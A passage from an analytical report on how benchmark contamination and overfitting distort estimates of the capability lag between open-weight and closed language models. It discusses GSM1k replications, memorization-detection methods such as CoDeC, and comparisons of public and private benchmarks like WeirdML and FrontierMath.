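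| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | open-weight | 87.2 | 84.6 | 2.6 |

On both tests, GPT-4o is the best closed model and Llama 3 70B Instruct is the best open-weight one. The gap between them grows from 1.7 points on the old questions to 2.9 on the new ones, a differential inflation of 1.2 points. If we treat the four scores as independent, the sampling error on that figure is about three points either way, so the true value could easily be zero.

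Overfitting in a model family biases the measured lag only if one of its models is the top-scoring open model. Even much more overfitting in Phi and Mistral would not have changed the gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Within the Llama 3 family, the 8B Instruct model lost 6.2 points and the 70B one only 1.4, so estimating the bias from the smaller model's drop would give a figure more than four times too large.

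Inflated scores distorted some comparisons below the frontier. Math-Shepherd, with 7 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by 6.6 points on GSM8k but by only 0.4 on GSM1k. It also beat Google's Gemini Pro on GSM8k but lost to it on GSM1k. A company choosing a small model by its GSM8k score could have been badly misled. Estimates of the average lag over several years could also be too short if overfitted models had the top open-weight scores for part of that time.

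When the lag is estimated from a single test, a small change in the top models' scores can greatly change the estimate. Llama 3 70B came out in April 2024, a month before GPT-4o. It scored 0.3 points above GPT-4 on GSM8k, so by that test it had no lag at release. On GSM1k it scored 2.3 points below GPT-4, which had been out for 13 months by then. But neither model's change between the two tests is statistically distinguishable from zero, so this is not evidence that the true lag was 13 months.

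How the answers are marked makes an even bigger difference. The software took the last number in each response as the answer and counted it as wrong if it wasn't in the expected form. It gave Claude 3 Opus, a closed model, 80.2% on GSM8k, but when people read the model's answers, the score was 95.5%. This 15.3-point gap is almost twice the largest drop in the study, and it arose because Opus tended to add remarks after its answer. Automatic marking put Opus behind Phi-3 Medium, although Opus was among the best models available.

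We can check whether the result for the frontiers survives a change of method. Zhang and colleagues also tried a prompt with worked examples from outside GSM8k, and had people read the answers of 11 models. GPT-4o's lead over Llama 3 70B Instruct was larger on the new questions each time:

| Method | Lead on GSM8k (points) | Lead on GSM1k (points) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, automatic marking | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
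| Other prompt, automatic marking | 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Answers read by people | 4.5 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

The best guess is that Llama 3 70B's score was inflated by perhaps a point more than GPT-4o's. The three results use the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent results would be. Some other models' results depended much more on the prompt. DeepSeek's small math model scored 3.1 points higher on the new questions than on the old ones with the standard prompt, but 6.4 points lower with the other prompt.

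### Why the strongest models had small drops

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why the strongest models' scores dropped so little. The models' developers may have been more careful to keep test questions out of the training data, or the models may have seen the questions but become good enough at arithmetic that they would have solved them anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that Mistral cleaned the data for just one model. But when people read its answers, Mistral Large lost 1.7 points, not much less than Mixtral 8x22B Instruct. That difference is within the error too, but it makes Mistral Large a poor basis for the argument.

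Drops are also small near the top of the scale, because memorizing an answer helps only when the model could not have solved the problem. If a model can solve a share a of the problems without help and has memorized the answers to a randomly chosen share m, memorization raises its score by m × (1 − a). With 20% of the answers memorized, a model that can solve half the problems gains 10 points, but one that can solve 92% gains only 1.6.

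By this measure, Llama 3 70B Instruct looks no less contaminated than the models with the largest drops. It failed to solve 10% of the new problems, and its 1.4-point drop is 14% of that figure. Yi-6B-Chat failed to solve 64.3%, and its 8.0-point drop is 12% of that figure. The error on Llama's drop is over two points, so its true share could be zero. Even so, a small drop on GSM8k does not show that contamination has little effect on harder benchmarks, where the same amount of memorization could inflate a frontier model's score by much more.

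### When altered questions are harder for other reasons

Researchers can alter old problems instead of writing new ones. This takes less work, but the alteration can change more than whether the model has seen the question. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) turned 100 GSM8k problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They found lower scores on the new versions across 25 models. On GSM-NoOp, a variant that adds an irrelevant remark to each problem, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

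The study included both closed and open-weight models, but it is weak evidence of how they differ. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, all but one of its open-weight models had 9 billion parameters or fewer. A larger drop for open-weight models could therefore be due to their small size.

Later work has also cast doubt on the drops themselves. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* re-tests 20 open-weight models with a statistical method that gives each question its own difficulty. This matters because 50 versions of one problem contain much less information than 50 separate problems. In the re-test, many of the drops are statistically weak, and biases in the dataset explain part of them.

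*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) retests the effect of irrelevant remarks on three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their GSM-NoOp questions, so the new study used Claude Opus 4.6 to write remarks for 945 problems and GPT-5.5 to check whether each one was truly irrelevant. With all the remarks included, the models' scores fell about as much as in the original study. But only 117 remarks passed the check, and on those problems the drops were between zero and two points, none distinguishable from zero. One remark that failed was that referees had later changed three of a basketball player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, so it would be sensible to adjust the total. With only 117 problems left, the study could miss a drop of a few points, but not one of 30.

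*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tests no open-weight models and *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* tests no closed ones, so even together they provide no estimate of differential inflation. Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, did test both kinds, and they offer a clearer warning against blaming every drop on leaks. They joined pairs of GSM8k problems so that the answer to one became a number in the other. If a model solves 90% of the problems on each side, it should solve about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the pairs. Most models fell short of this expectation, some of them by a lot:

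| Model | Kind | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | closed | 1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | closed | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | closed | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | open-weight | 2.6 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | open-weight | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | open-weight | 21.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | open-weight | 27.5 |

The small or cheap models have the large shortfalls, whether they are open-weight or closed. Two of the large open-weight models did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the shortfalls measured contamination, GPT-4o mini would be far more contaminated than Llama 3 70B.

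Hosseini and colleagues checked for leaks by changing one number in the second problem of each pair and giving the models that problem alone. Most models did about as well on these as on the originals, so they had not simply memorized the answers. They struggled to keep track of two problems at once. They skipped steps in the first when the second was present, and made small errors in the second even after solving the first correctly. This check cannot exclude every kind of contamination, since a model that had learned the method for a leaked problem could apply it to the new number. The entirely new problems in GSM1k are a better test for this kind of contamination.

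Training on problems in a benchmark's style can still inflate a model's score. Hosseini and colleagues trained Google's open-weight Gemma 2 27B on GSM8k's official training problems, which are separate from the test. After 100 training steps, its scores had risen on both ordinary and paired problems. By 400 steps, its GSM8k score had risen further, but its score on the pairs had fallen. A close replica like GSM1k might not reveal that drop.

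### What it would take to repeat the exercise today

By mid-2024 the best models could solve nearly all of GSM1k. On Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, where people read the answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 96.6% and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B Instruct had 95.6%, each with an error of about one point. The ECI also rated the two models equal that summer, so inflated scores on public tests probably don't explain their near-tie. But both scores were close to the maximum, and some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the test. In one problem, Janet has finished 12 of 20 albums on a Thursday and wants to know how many she must listen to each day to finish by Saturday. The official answer is 4, which is right only if she listens to no more on Thursday.

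Scale AI retired the leaderboard in January 2025. Anyone can now download Scale AI's *gsm1k* from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so new models may have trained on these questions too. Even in 2024, Zhang and colleagues had to send the questions to the developers of closed models to test those models, though they held back a few spare problems in case of a leak.

GSM1k therefore estimates score inflation for individual models from 2024 on one easy test, but it cannot give a lag in months for today's models. Someone could replicate a harder benchmark, but it would need many questions to give a precise estimate. Suppose the open and closed frontiers both score about 60% on a current test, and the test and its replica each have 1,200 questions. With independent errors, the estimate of differential inflation would be uncertain by about 5.5 percentage points either way. By the rough conversion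 used earlier, that is two points on the ECI, or about two months of lag. The error would be smaller if the two models tended to fail on the same questions. However, few hard benchmarks have close to 1,200 questions, and new ones would be expensive to produce. Scale AI paid its writers $20 to $25 an hour for grade-school problems, and people who can write and check research-level questions charge far more.

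## Training experiments and tests for memorized questions

Writing a fresh copy of a hard benchmark is expensive, so researchers also study score inflation by searching a model's training data for test questions, adding test questions to the data on purpose to see how much the score rises, or checking a finished model for signs of memorization. In one experiment that added test questions, the score rose by 22 points. Most of these methods require access to a model's weights or training data, so researchers can learn much more from them about inflation in open-weight models than about how inflation differs between open and closed models.

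### Searching the training data of Olmo 3

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few capable models with published training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched this data for semantic duplicates, which are texts equivalent to a test question even if worded differently. For each test question, they found the closest training texts with an embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. They then used another language model to judge which of these texts were duplicates. They searched all the data from the later stages of training, but only 1% of that from pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage.

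They found duplicates for every question in MBPP, a set of elementary Python exercises, and for 76% of the contest problems in a CodeForces test set. The 76% comes from the current version of the paper, dated November; the first version, from February 2026, gave 78%. The share depends on how many texts the judge checks for each problem. It would have been 28% with only the closest text, so a wider search would probably find more than 76%.

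Many of these duplicates are probably coincidences, since programmers often write the same simple functions that MBPP asks for, such as one that flattens a nested list. But coincidence can't explain why Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of about half the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are probably the reason. They also warn against concluding that Olmo is unusually contaminated. Its developers had worked hard to filter out test questions, and outsiders can't run the same search on other companies' data.

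### How much training on duplicates raises scores

MuSR includes 250 murder mysteries in which the model must decide which of two suspects is guilty. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of these in Olmo 3's data, which made MuSR a good test case. They created duplicates of half the mysteries by generating new stories with the same underlying logic, then trained Olmo 3 on them along with worked solutions. The model's score rose from 66% to 88%, and the gain was just as large on the half for which it had seen no duplicates. On True Detective, a different set of detective puzzles, the score rose only from 28.3% to 29.8%. Similar subject matter was not enough to produce the gain on MuSR, since training on texts that were merely close to its questions by the embedding measure left the score between 65% and 69%.

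The other benchmarks gave less clear results. Duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and one way of making them lowered the score by more than eight points. Duplicates of MBPP exercises raised the score on unseen exercises by 7 points, but they also raised the score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model seems to have learned something about programming. The flat True Detective result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Olmo 3 scores close to chance on that test, and a test far too hard for a model can't show a modest improvement.

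Real training data contains far more unrelated material, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a lower proportion of duplicates. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with duplicates of half the MuSR mysteries and trained three small open-weight models on the mixture. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen mysteries than models trained on the ordinary examples alone. For Olmo 3, more than half of that difference arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse in the second half of training.

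The four-month lag would double if every benchmark in the Epoch Capabilities Index gave open-weight models a boost of ten points and closed models none, but neither condition looks likely. The dose of duplicates used in the training experiment was based on the rate found for MBPP, whose exercises are so basic that the web is full of them, whereas the natural rate for MuSR was zero. Closed models probably get a boost too. Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed developers' data to contain more duplicates than Olmo's, because developers now often generate rephrased training text on purpose.

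### Why new questions of an old kind can miss the inflation

The most important result for the lag is that the score rose equally on mysteries with and without duplicates in the training data. If somebody had run a fresh-set replication on this model, with new murder mysteries written by MuSR's method, the model would have scored about 88% on both the old and the new ones. The replication would have shown zero inflation, even though training on duplicates had added 22 points.

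Whether those 22 points are inflation depends on how broadly we define "questions of the same kind". The gain carries over to new MuSR mysteries, so by a narrow definition it is real ability. But a company that wants a model to reason about evidence, or a government worried about what a model can do, cares about more than one style of puzzle, and most of the gain may be worthless to them. GSM1k also can't distinguish broader ability from practice on one kind of question. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B scored only slightly lower on it than on GSM8k, which shows that neither depended much on GSM8k's exact questions, but either could have gained a lot from practice on similar ones.

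A new kind of task is a stricter check, because developers can't have trained on close equivalents of a format that didn't exist yet. But the results are harder to interpret. If an open-weight model matches a closed one on MuSR but scores lower on a new kind of puzzle, its developers may have trained it more on MuSR, or it may be worse at something else the new puzzle requires.

Replications do better at catching verbatim leaks. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on web text containing copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. The models' scores rose through memorization rather than generalization, so new problems would have exposed the improvement. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained on exact copies of half of MBPP, the score rose by 16.6 points on that half and only 2.4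 on the other. Training on exact copies of half of MuSR, however, inflated scores on both halves equally, perhaps because the mysteries are all constructed the same way.

Rewording the old questions takes less work than writing new ones, but it misses even more of the effect of contamination. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) deliberately trained four models on 100 test questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on those questions and by 19 on paraphrases that kept the numbers and the answer. An audit that compares originals with paraphrases would detect only the 6-point difference. Opoku and Banahene estimate that such an audit misses 76% of the effect, with an interval from 50% to 113%. GSM1k's problems have new numbers and new answers, so they would reveal some of the effect that paraphrases miss.

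### How CoDeC tests for memorized data

CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, looks for contamination without any new questions. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, describe four steps:

1. Take a question from the benchmark and record the average log-probability that the model assigns to its tokens. This is the model's confidence in the text. The model doesn't have to answer anything.
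2. Put another question from the same benchmark, chosen at random, in front of the first, and record the confidence in the original question again.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second.
4. Repeat this for every question. The CoDeC score is the percentage of questions for which confidence fell.

If confidence falls for 150 questions out of 200, the score is 75%.

An extra example usually raises a model's confidence when the benchmark is unfamiliar, because it shows the style, typical length and vocabulary of the questions. In their 2025 preprint, Zawalski and colleagues compare this to giving a mathematician some past Olympiad problems during the contest, which would teach a lot about what to expect to someone who had never seen one, but nothing to someone who had already solved them all. A model that has memorized the benchmark may also become less confident, because it predicts each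 word partly by recalling the memorized sequence, and a second memorized text in front can disrupt that recall.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. Datasets a model had trained on scored higher than those it had not in 99.9% of comparisons, against 76% to 90% for three older methods. The training datasets were mostly general sources, such as parts of the Pile (a large collection of web text, papers and code), while the others included recent benchmarks and news, so some of the difference could reflect the type of text. In a second check, which avoids this problem, they trained four models further on various datasets, and the CoDeC score for the added dataset rose above 90% each time.

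CoDeC can also detect some training on similar questions that a replication misses. After training on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, a model had a high CoDeC score even on MMLU questions it had not seen. But this doesn't always happen. Qwen 2.5's developers trained it on GSM8k's official training problems, after removing those that overlapped heavily with the test. The 1.5-billion-parameter chat version had a CoDeC score of 100% on the training problems but only 27% on the test. Zawalski and colleagues regard this as a success, since the model had not seen the test. However, Hosseini and colleagues found that training on GSM8k's training problems raised another model's GSM8k score, so a low CoDeC score doesn't rule out that such training raised a model's test score.

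### CoDeC scores of open-weight models

Zawalski and colleagues then ran CoDeC on more than 40 models, all open-weight. They treat a score above 80% as a red flag, and most scores were well below that. These are some of the results, in percent, for two sets of competition problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), GSM8k and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GSM8k test | HellaSwag test |
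|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 84 | 80 | 47 | 64 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 40 | 80 | 53 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61 | 68 | 11 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 | 17 | 19 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | – | 16 | 10 | 1 |

Microsoft's Phi models stand out on HellaSwag, where every model from another developer scored 13% or less. Phi was also one of the families that overfitted most clearly to GSM8k, so two unrelated methods gave similar results for Phi.

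A CoDeC score around 60% is not evidence of contamination on its own. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62% on AIME 2025, a contest held months after Meta released the model. It can't have been trained on those problems. An AIME set also has only 30 problems, and CoDeC needs about 100 for a stable result.

Comparing one model's scores across two years of the contest is more informative. Qwen2.5 72B, released between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, scored 61% on the first and 6% on the second. Three smaller base models in the family show nearly the same difference. This suggests Alibaba's training data included the 2024 problems or something close to them. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5 72B scored 68% on the problems but 8% on the official solutions, which would fit a developer training on known problems with newly written solutions.

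The largest models mostly had low CoDeC scores. Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron scored 66% on AIME 2024, while the 253-billion-parameter version scored 0%. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that large models solve problems by general methods and have less need to memorize. If so, the large models used to measure the lag may have less inflated benchmark scores than smaller models in the same families, as with Llama 3 on GSM1k. But *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes an experiment in which contamination affected larger models more. CoDeC scores also don't measure how many points contamination adds to a benchmark score, so even an accurate one can't be subtracted to correct for it. And the table of 40 models includes no Kimi or GLM models and only small models derived from DeepSeek's R1, so it leaves out the open models that have recently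 been the most capable.

### Why the evidence piles up on the open side

The methods need different kinds of access:

| Method | What it needs | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for duplicates | the training data | very few, such as Olmo | no |
| CoDeC | probabilities for a given text | yes | mostly no |
| Replications and recall tests | the model's answers | yes | yes |

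Some closed-model services return probabilities for text the model writes, but CoDeC needs probabilities for text the user supplies. Zawalski and colleagues note that these could be estimated by querying a closed model many times, though this would make the scores noisier.

Suppose there are ten open-weight and ten closed models, and five of each have trained on a benchmark. Researchers with a perfect detector that works only on open weights will report five contaminated open-weight models and no contaminated closed ones. More studies of this kind can only add to the count of contaminated open-weight models, even if closed models are more contaminated. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) also argues that detection can reveal a problem but never prove that there is none, so a clean result is inconclusive. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found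 that further reinforcement learning hid the evidence of earlier contamination better, and developers of both kinds of model now use reinforcement learning heavily.

CoDeC's contamination warnings for Phi and the duplicates in Olmo 3 are good evidence that open-weight scores are somewhat inflated, but almost no evidence that closed scores are less inflated.

### Methods that work on both kinds of model

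When researchers do test closed models, they find contamination there too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of bug-fixing tasks from public software projects, and the fixes are available online. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called the benchmark increasingly contaminated. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had found three closed models that could recite some of the official fixes: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The Decoder also noted that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in saying so, since contamination can inflate the scores of its rivals, especially open-weight ones.

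According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorization and excluding flagged tasks from the headline scores. If an open-weight developer reports scores on the full set, comparing the two published scores will understate the lag, even if both models memorized the same number of fixes.

Contamination seems to inflate scores more on harder tasks. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed contaminated tasks from SWE-bench Verified and recalculated the scores of the ten leading entries. Overall scores fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms. All ten entries' scores fell by more than 20% on tasks that take a person one to four hours, and by less than 10% on quicker tasks. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which memorized answers help most on problems a model can't otherwise solve.

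Recall tests are well suited to comparing open-weight and closed models because they need only the models' answers. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), experts split each SWE-bench bug report into pieces and reveal them one at a time, from vague to specific. The model can't see the code, so if it names the right file or writes the actual fix after a few vague hints, it is probably remembering. However, a model can pass part of such a test by guessing well. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time on code from outside it.

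Two recent studies each applied a single method to both open and closed models. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) tested the closed GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open-weight Phi-3.5-V and InternVL-2.5 on altered versions of benchmark questions that combine images and text. All four scored higher on the altered versions, with the largest gain for Phi, so there was no sign of contamination in either group. However, the study assumed these models were uncontaminated and used them to check its method for false positives. The altered questions may also have been easier, which could hide slight inflation in the original scores.

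*DDBench* (2026) is closer to the comparison we need. It tested ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, on fixing bugs from public software for distributed systems. To look for memorization, it compared the models' successful fixes with the official ones and checked whether the models did better on older bugs or more popular projects. It found no strong evidence of memorization. This is mildly reassuring about new benchmarks built from public material, but it doesn't show how much memorization inflates open or closed models' scores on the older benchmarks in Epoch AI's index.

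Opoku and Banahene's audit would also work on both open and closed models, since it needs only whether each answer is right or wrong. They ran it on five open models and found no clear advantage on the public wording of GSM8k or a science exam. Anyone willing to pay for the queries could run it on Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. It would need far more than the 200 questions per benchmark they used, because their rule for declaring contamination detected a planted ten-point advantage in at most 11% of audits. The audit would also miss most of what a model had learned from the leaked questions, but if it missed a similar share for both models, comparing their measured advantages would still show which model's score was more inflated.

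## The lag on public benchmarks and on private ones

If published questions inflate open-weight models' scores more than closed models' scores, open-weight models should be further behind on tests whose questions are secret. Anyone with enough scores from both kinds of test can check this without access to weights or training data. Håvard Tveit Ihle, who runs a private benchmark called WeirdML, and a co-author made the comparison in *How far behind are open models?* (late May 2026), using about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks. They estimate that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. In both groups, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and grew afterwards.

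Taken at face value, this means that public benchmarks understate the lag by about four months, or almost half. This is the most direct estimate of the correction. But contamination and tuning probably account for less than four months, because most of the known flaws in the data lengthen the private lag or shorten the public one, and the two groups of benchmarks test different skills.

### A clock for every threshold

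For each benchmark, Ihle and a co-author set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. They measure the time between the first closed model reaching a threshold and the first open-weight model reaching it, and each of these lags is one data point. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first model to cross several thresholds on various benchmarks. R1 crossed some of the same thresholds when it came out 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, so the lag at those thresholds was 4.3 months.

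They date this data point to January 2025, when the gap closed, rather than September 2024, when it opened. Dating gaps by when they opened would make the most recent estimates too short. A gap that opened in March 2026 and was still open in May has no final length yet, so the estimate for March could include only gaps that open-weight models had closed quickly.

The resulting figure differs slightly from the backward-looking lag defined earlier, which is the age of the first closed model to reach an open-weight model's score. Suppose that on some test Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 41% on 20 June 2024, when no earlier model had reached 35%, that o1-preview scored 52% that September, and that R1 later scored 51%. R1 crosses the thresholds at 35%, 40%, 45% and 50% at once. The lower two give a lag of 7 months, measured from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the upper two give 4.3 months, measured from o1-preview.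 Each pair of models counts only once per benchmark, so this test adds two data points with an average of 5.7 months, although R1's backward-looking lag is only 4.3 months.

This has confused readers. One asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 when Grok 4, a closed model only about half a year older, had a higher score. Ihle replied that Kimi K2.5 was less than ten months behind, but had closed a gap that had lasted about ten months. Both headline ranges are therefore somewhat longer than they would be under the earlier definition, and are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's average of four months. The difference is larger when open-weight models improve in big jumps, or when they are tested so rarely that they appear to.

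Rare testing can also distort the lag, because a later model may be counted as the first to cross a threshold. The lag comes out too long if the untested model is open-weight and too short if it is closed. Claude Opus 4.7 therefore judged for each threshold whether the recorded models were plausibly the first to cross, and rejected a data point if a missing model would probably have changed the lag by much. Ihle and the co-author overruled some of the rejections but none of the acceptances. They published the reasons along with the data and code, so others can redo the selection. Their 90% bands come from resampling the accepted points and don't include the uncertainty about which points to accept.

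They also repeated the analysis with only Chinese open-weight models. The results were nearly the same for the period since July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, but the lag was longer before that.

### WeirdML and its hidden tasks

*WeirdML* tests whether a model can write machine-learning code for unusual datasets. In one task, each example is a set of 512 points, some of which trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, while the rest are noise. The model has to write a program that learns from 1,000 examples to name the shape. In another task, the program has to predict the result of a chess game between beginners from the list of moves, and half the time the last move is missing so that it doesn't give the result away. Each program has two minutes to train and make its predictions on a modest graphics card. A run allows up to five submissions, and only the best one counts.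 After each submission, the model gets the program's accuracy and any error messages. Most models get at least five runs on each of the 17 tasks.

Ihle has publicly described six of the tasks and given only the names of the others, so a developer could practise on part of the benchmark but not most of it.

The first version, *WeirdML Benchmark*, had only those six tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 50.9%, and the best open-weight model was DeepSeek V3 with 37.4%. Llama 3.1 405B scored 23.0%, although it had been level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI in the summer of 2024. Inflated public scores may explain only part of that difference, because Ihle tested a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October, and ran Llama as a compressed copy with roughly four bits per weight, which may have made it worse.

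In 2025 Ihle used a larger version of the benchmark to compare the best open-weight and closed models since GPT-4. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, the 405B Llama model took more than a year to match GPT-4. R1 came out four months after o1-preview but did not catch up with OpenAI's reasoning models, and neither did the updated R1 of May 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 only roughly matched DeepSeek. Eleven months after o1-preview, open-weight models still had not matched the advance it began. Ihle called these conclusions tentative because they relied on very few models. However, on the composite score of Cloutier and colleagues, the updated R1 had caught up with o1-preview after eight and a half months, and on some of the benchmarks in the 2026 analysis, the first R1 had caught up with it after 4.3 months.

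Open-weight models reached about o1's level later that year. The news site Aigazine reported a score of 42.1% for Kimi K2 Thinking, the second-highest among open-weight models after OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and Ihle has described 43.2% as comparable to o1. But by early 2026 the closed model GPT-5.3 had scored 79.3%. In April, Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects wrote that open-weight models were very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2. Lambert presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones do, but thinks it would be naive to attribute their position to overfitting alone.

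In June, GLM-5.2 became the clear best open-weight model on WeirdML, in 16th place overall, according to Ihle, whom the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*. Ihle also said that GLM was improving faster than expected. The models ahead of GLM-5.2 included versions of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI first released in December 2025, and a few Geminis, perhaps including November's Gemini 3 Pro. GLM-5.2 therefore probably lagged by six or seven months on WeirdML. On the Artificial Analysis index, it lagged by 3.4 months. Even for a single model, with no averaging over thresholds, the lag was about three months longer on the private test than on the widely used index.

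WeirdML may not separate the best models for much longer. GPT-5.5 scores 84.9% on the regular test. In *Agentic WeirdML*, where a model can explore the data and try out its code before submitting, GPT-5.5 averages 88.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 87.9%. A model that matched the best recorded result on every task would score 92.3%.

### Most of the flaws make the difference too large

Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and rent the open-weight model from another company that promises not to store anything. Ihle, METR and Epoch AI all do this. A bug or poor setup at that company may lower the model's scores a little. Ihle and the co-author point out that comparing several hosts can expose the problem but can't rule it out. This risk doesn't apply to closed models, because their developers or chosen partners run them. Bad hosting therefore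 lengthens the measured lag, mainly on private benchmarks.

Luck also lengthens the measured lag, because the first model to cross a threshold is often one that scored above its true ability, and benchmarks usually test more closed models than open-weight ones. Suppose five closed models and one open-weight model would all average 48% over repeated tests, and each score has a standard error of 3 points. The best of the five closed scores will be about 51.5% on average, enough to cross the 50% threshold, while the open-weight model will average 48%. Ihle and the co-author acknowledge this bias and suggest that a method like the ECI's could estimate it, but they did not correct for it. The bias affects both public and private benchmarks, and is worse on tests with few questions and few open-weight entrants. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a private set that had 48 problems in its first version, neighbouring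 thresholds are only two or three problems apart.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level math problems written for Epoch AI. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems. OpenAI has the solutions to all but 50 of them, for which it receives only the questions. According to a statement from Epoch AI in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, OpenAI has verbally agreed not to train on the material. If OpenAI's models still benefited from this access, closed models reached score thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, and the lag measured on private benchmarks is too long.

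There is some evidence that OpenAI's models did not gain much from its access to FrontierMath problems. OpenAI has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the withheld 20 (50%). If OpenAI had trained on its share, one would expect a higher score on the 28. But the withheld problems could be easier, which might hide a modest advantage on the others. Scores from other developers' models on the two subsets would help settle this, since those developers had access to neither.

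FrontierMath also had ordinary errors. Two weeks after Ihle and the co-author published, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). A wrong answer key lowers the scores of open-weight and closed models alike, so it isn't clear whether the errors made the measured lag too long or too short.

The two ARC-AGI benchmarks in the private group use the semi-private questions. Developers of closed models receive these questions during testing, but developers of open-weight models don't, so any leak would lengthen the lag measured on private benchmarks. Ihle and the co-author raise this problem only for ARC-AGI, but testing a closed model on WeirdML or any other private benchmark also requires sending it the tasks.

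On the public side, the main problem is who produced the scores. Claude Opus 4.7 checked this for all 17 benchmarks, with these results:

| How comparable the scores are | Public benchmarks | Private benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One independent evaluator ran every model in the same way | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR Time Horizons |
| Mostly comparable, with a caveat | Aider Polyglot, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, FictionLiveBench |
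| Largely self-reported or submitted, or not run comparably | GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Terminal-Bench | none |

Developers tend to report scores from settings that suit their own models. Much of the effect cancels out if open-weight and closed developers both do this, but not on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, because the closed scores there come mostly from an independent evaluator. Epoch AI's collection of scores, the main source for the analysis, had almost no Chinese open-weight models on that test, so Ihle and the co-author added five from public or self-reported sources. These five account for every open-weight crossing on the test. If their scores came from favourable settings, the measured public lag would be too short even if no question had leaked.

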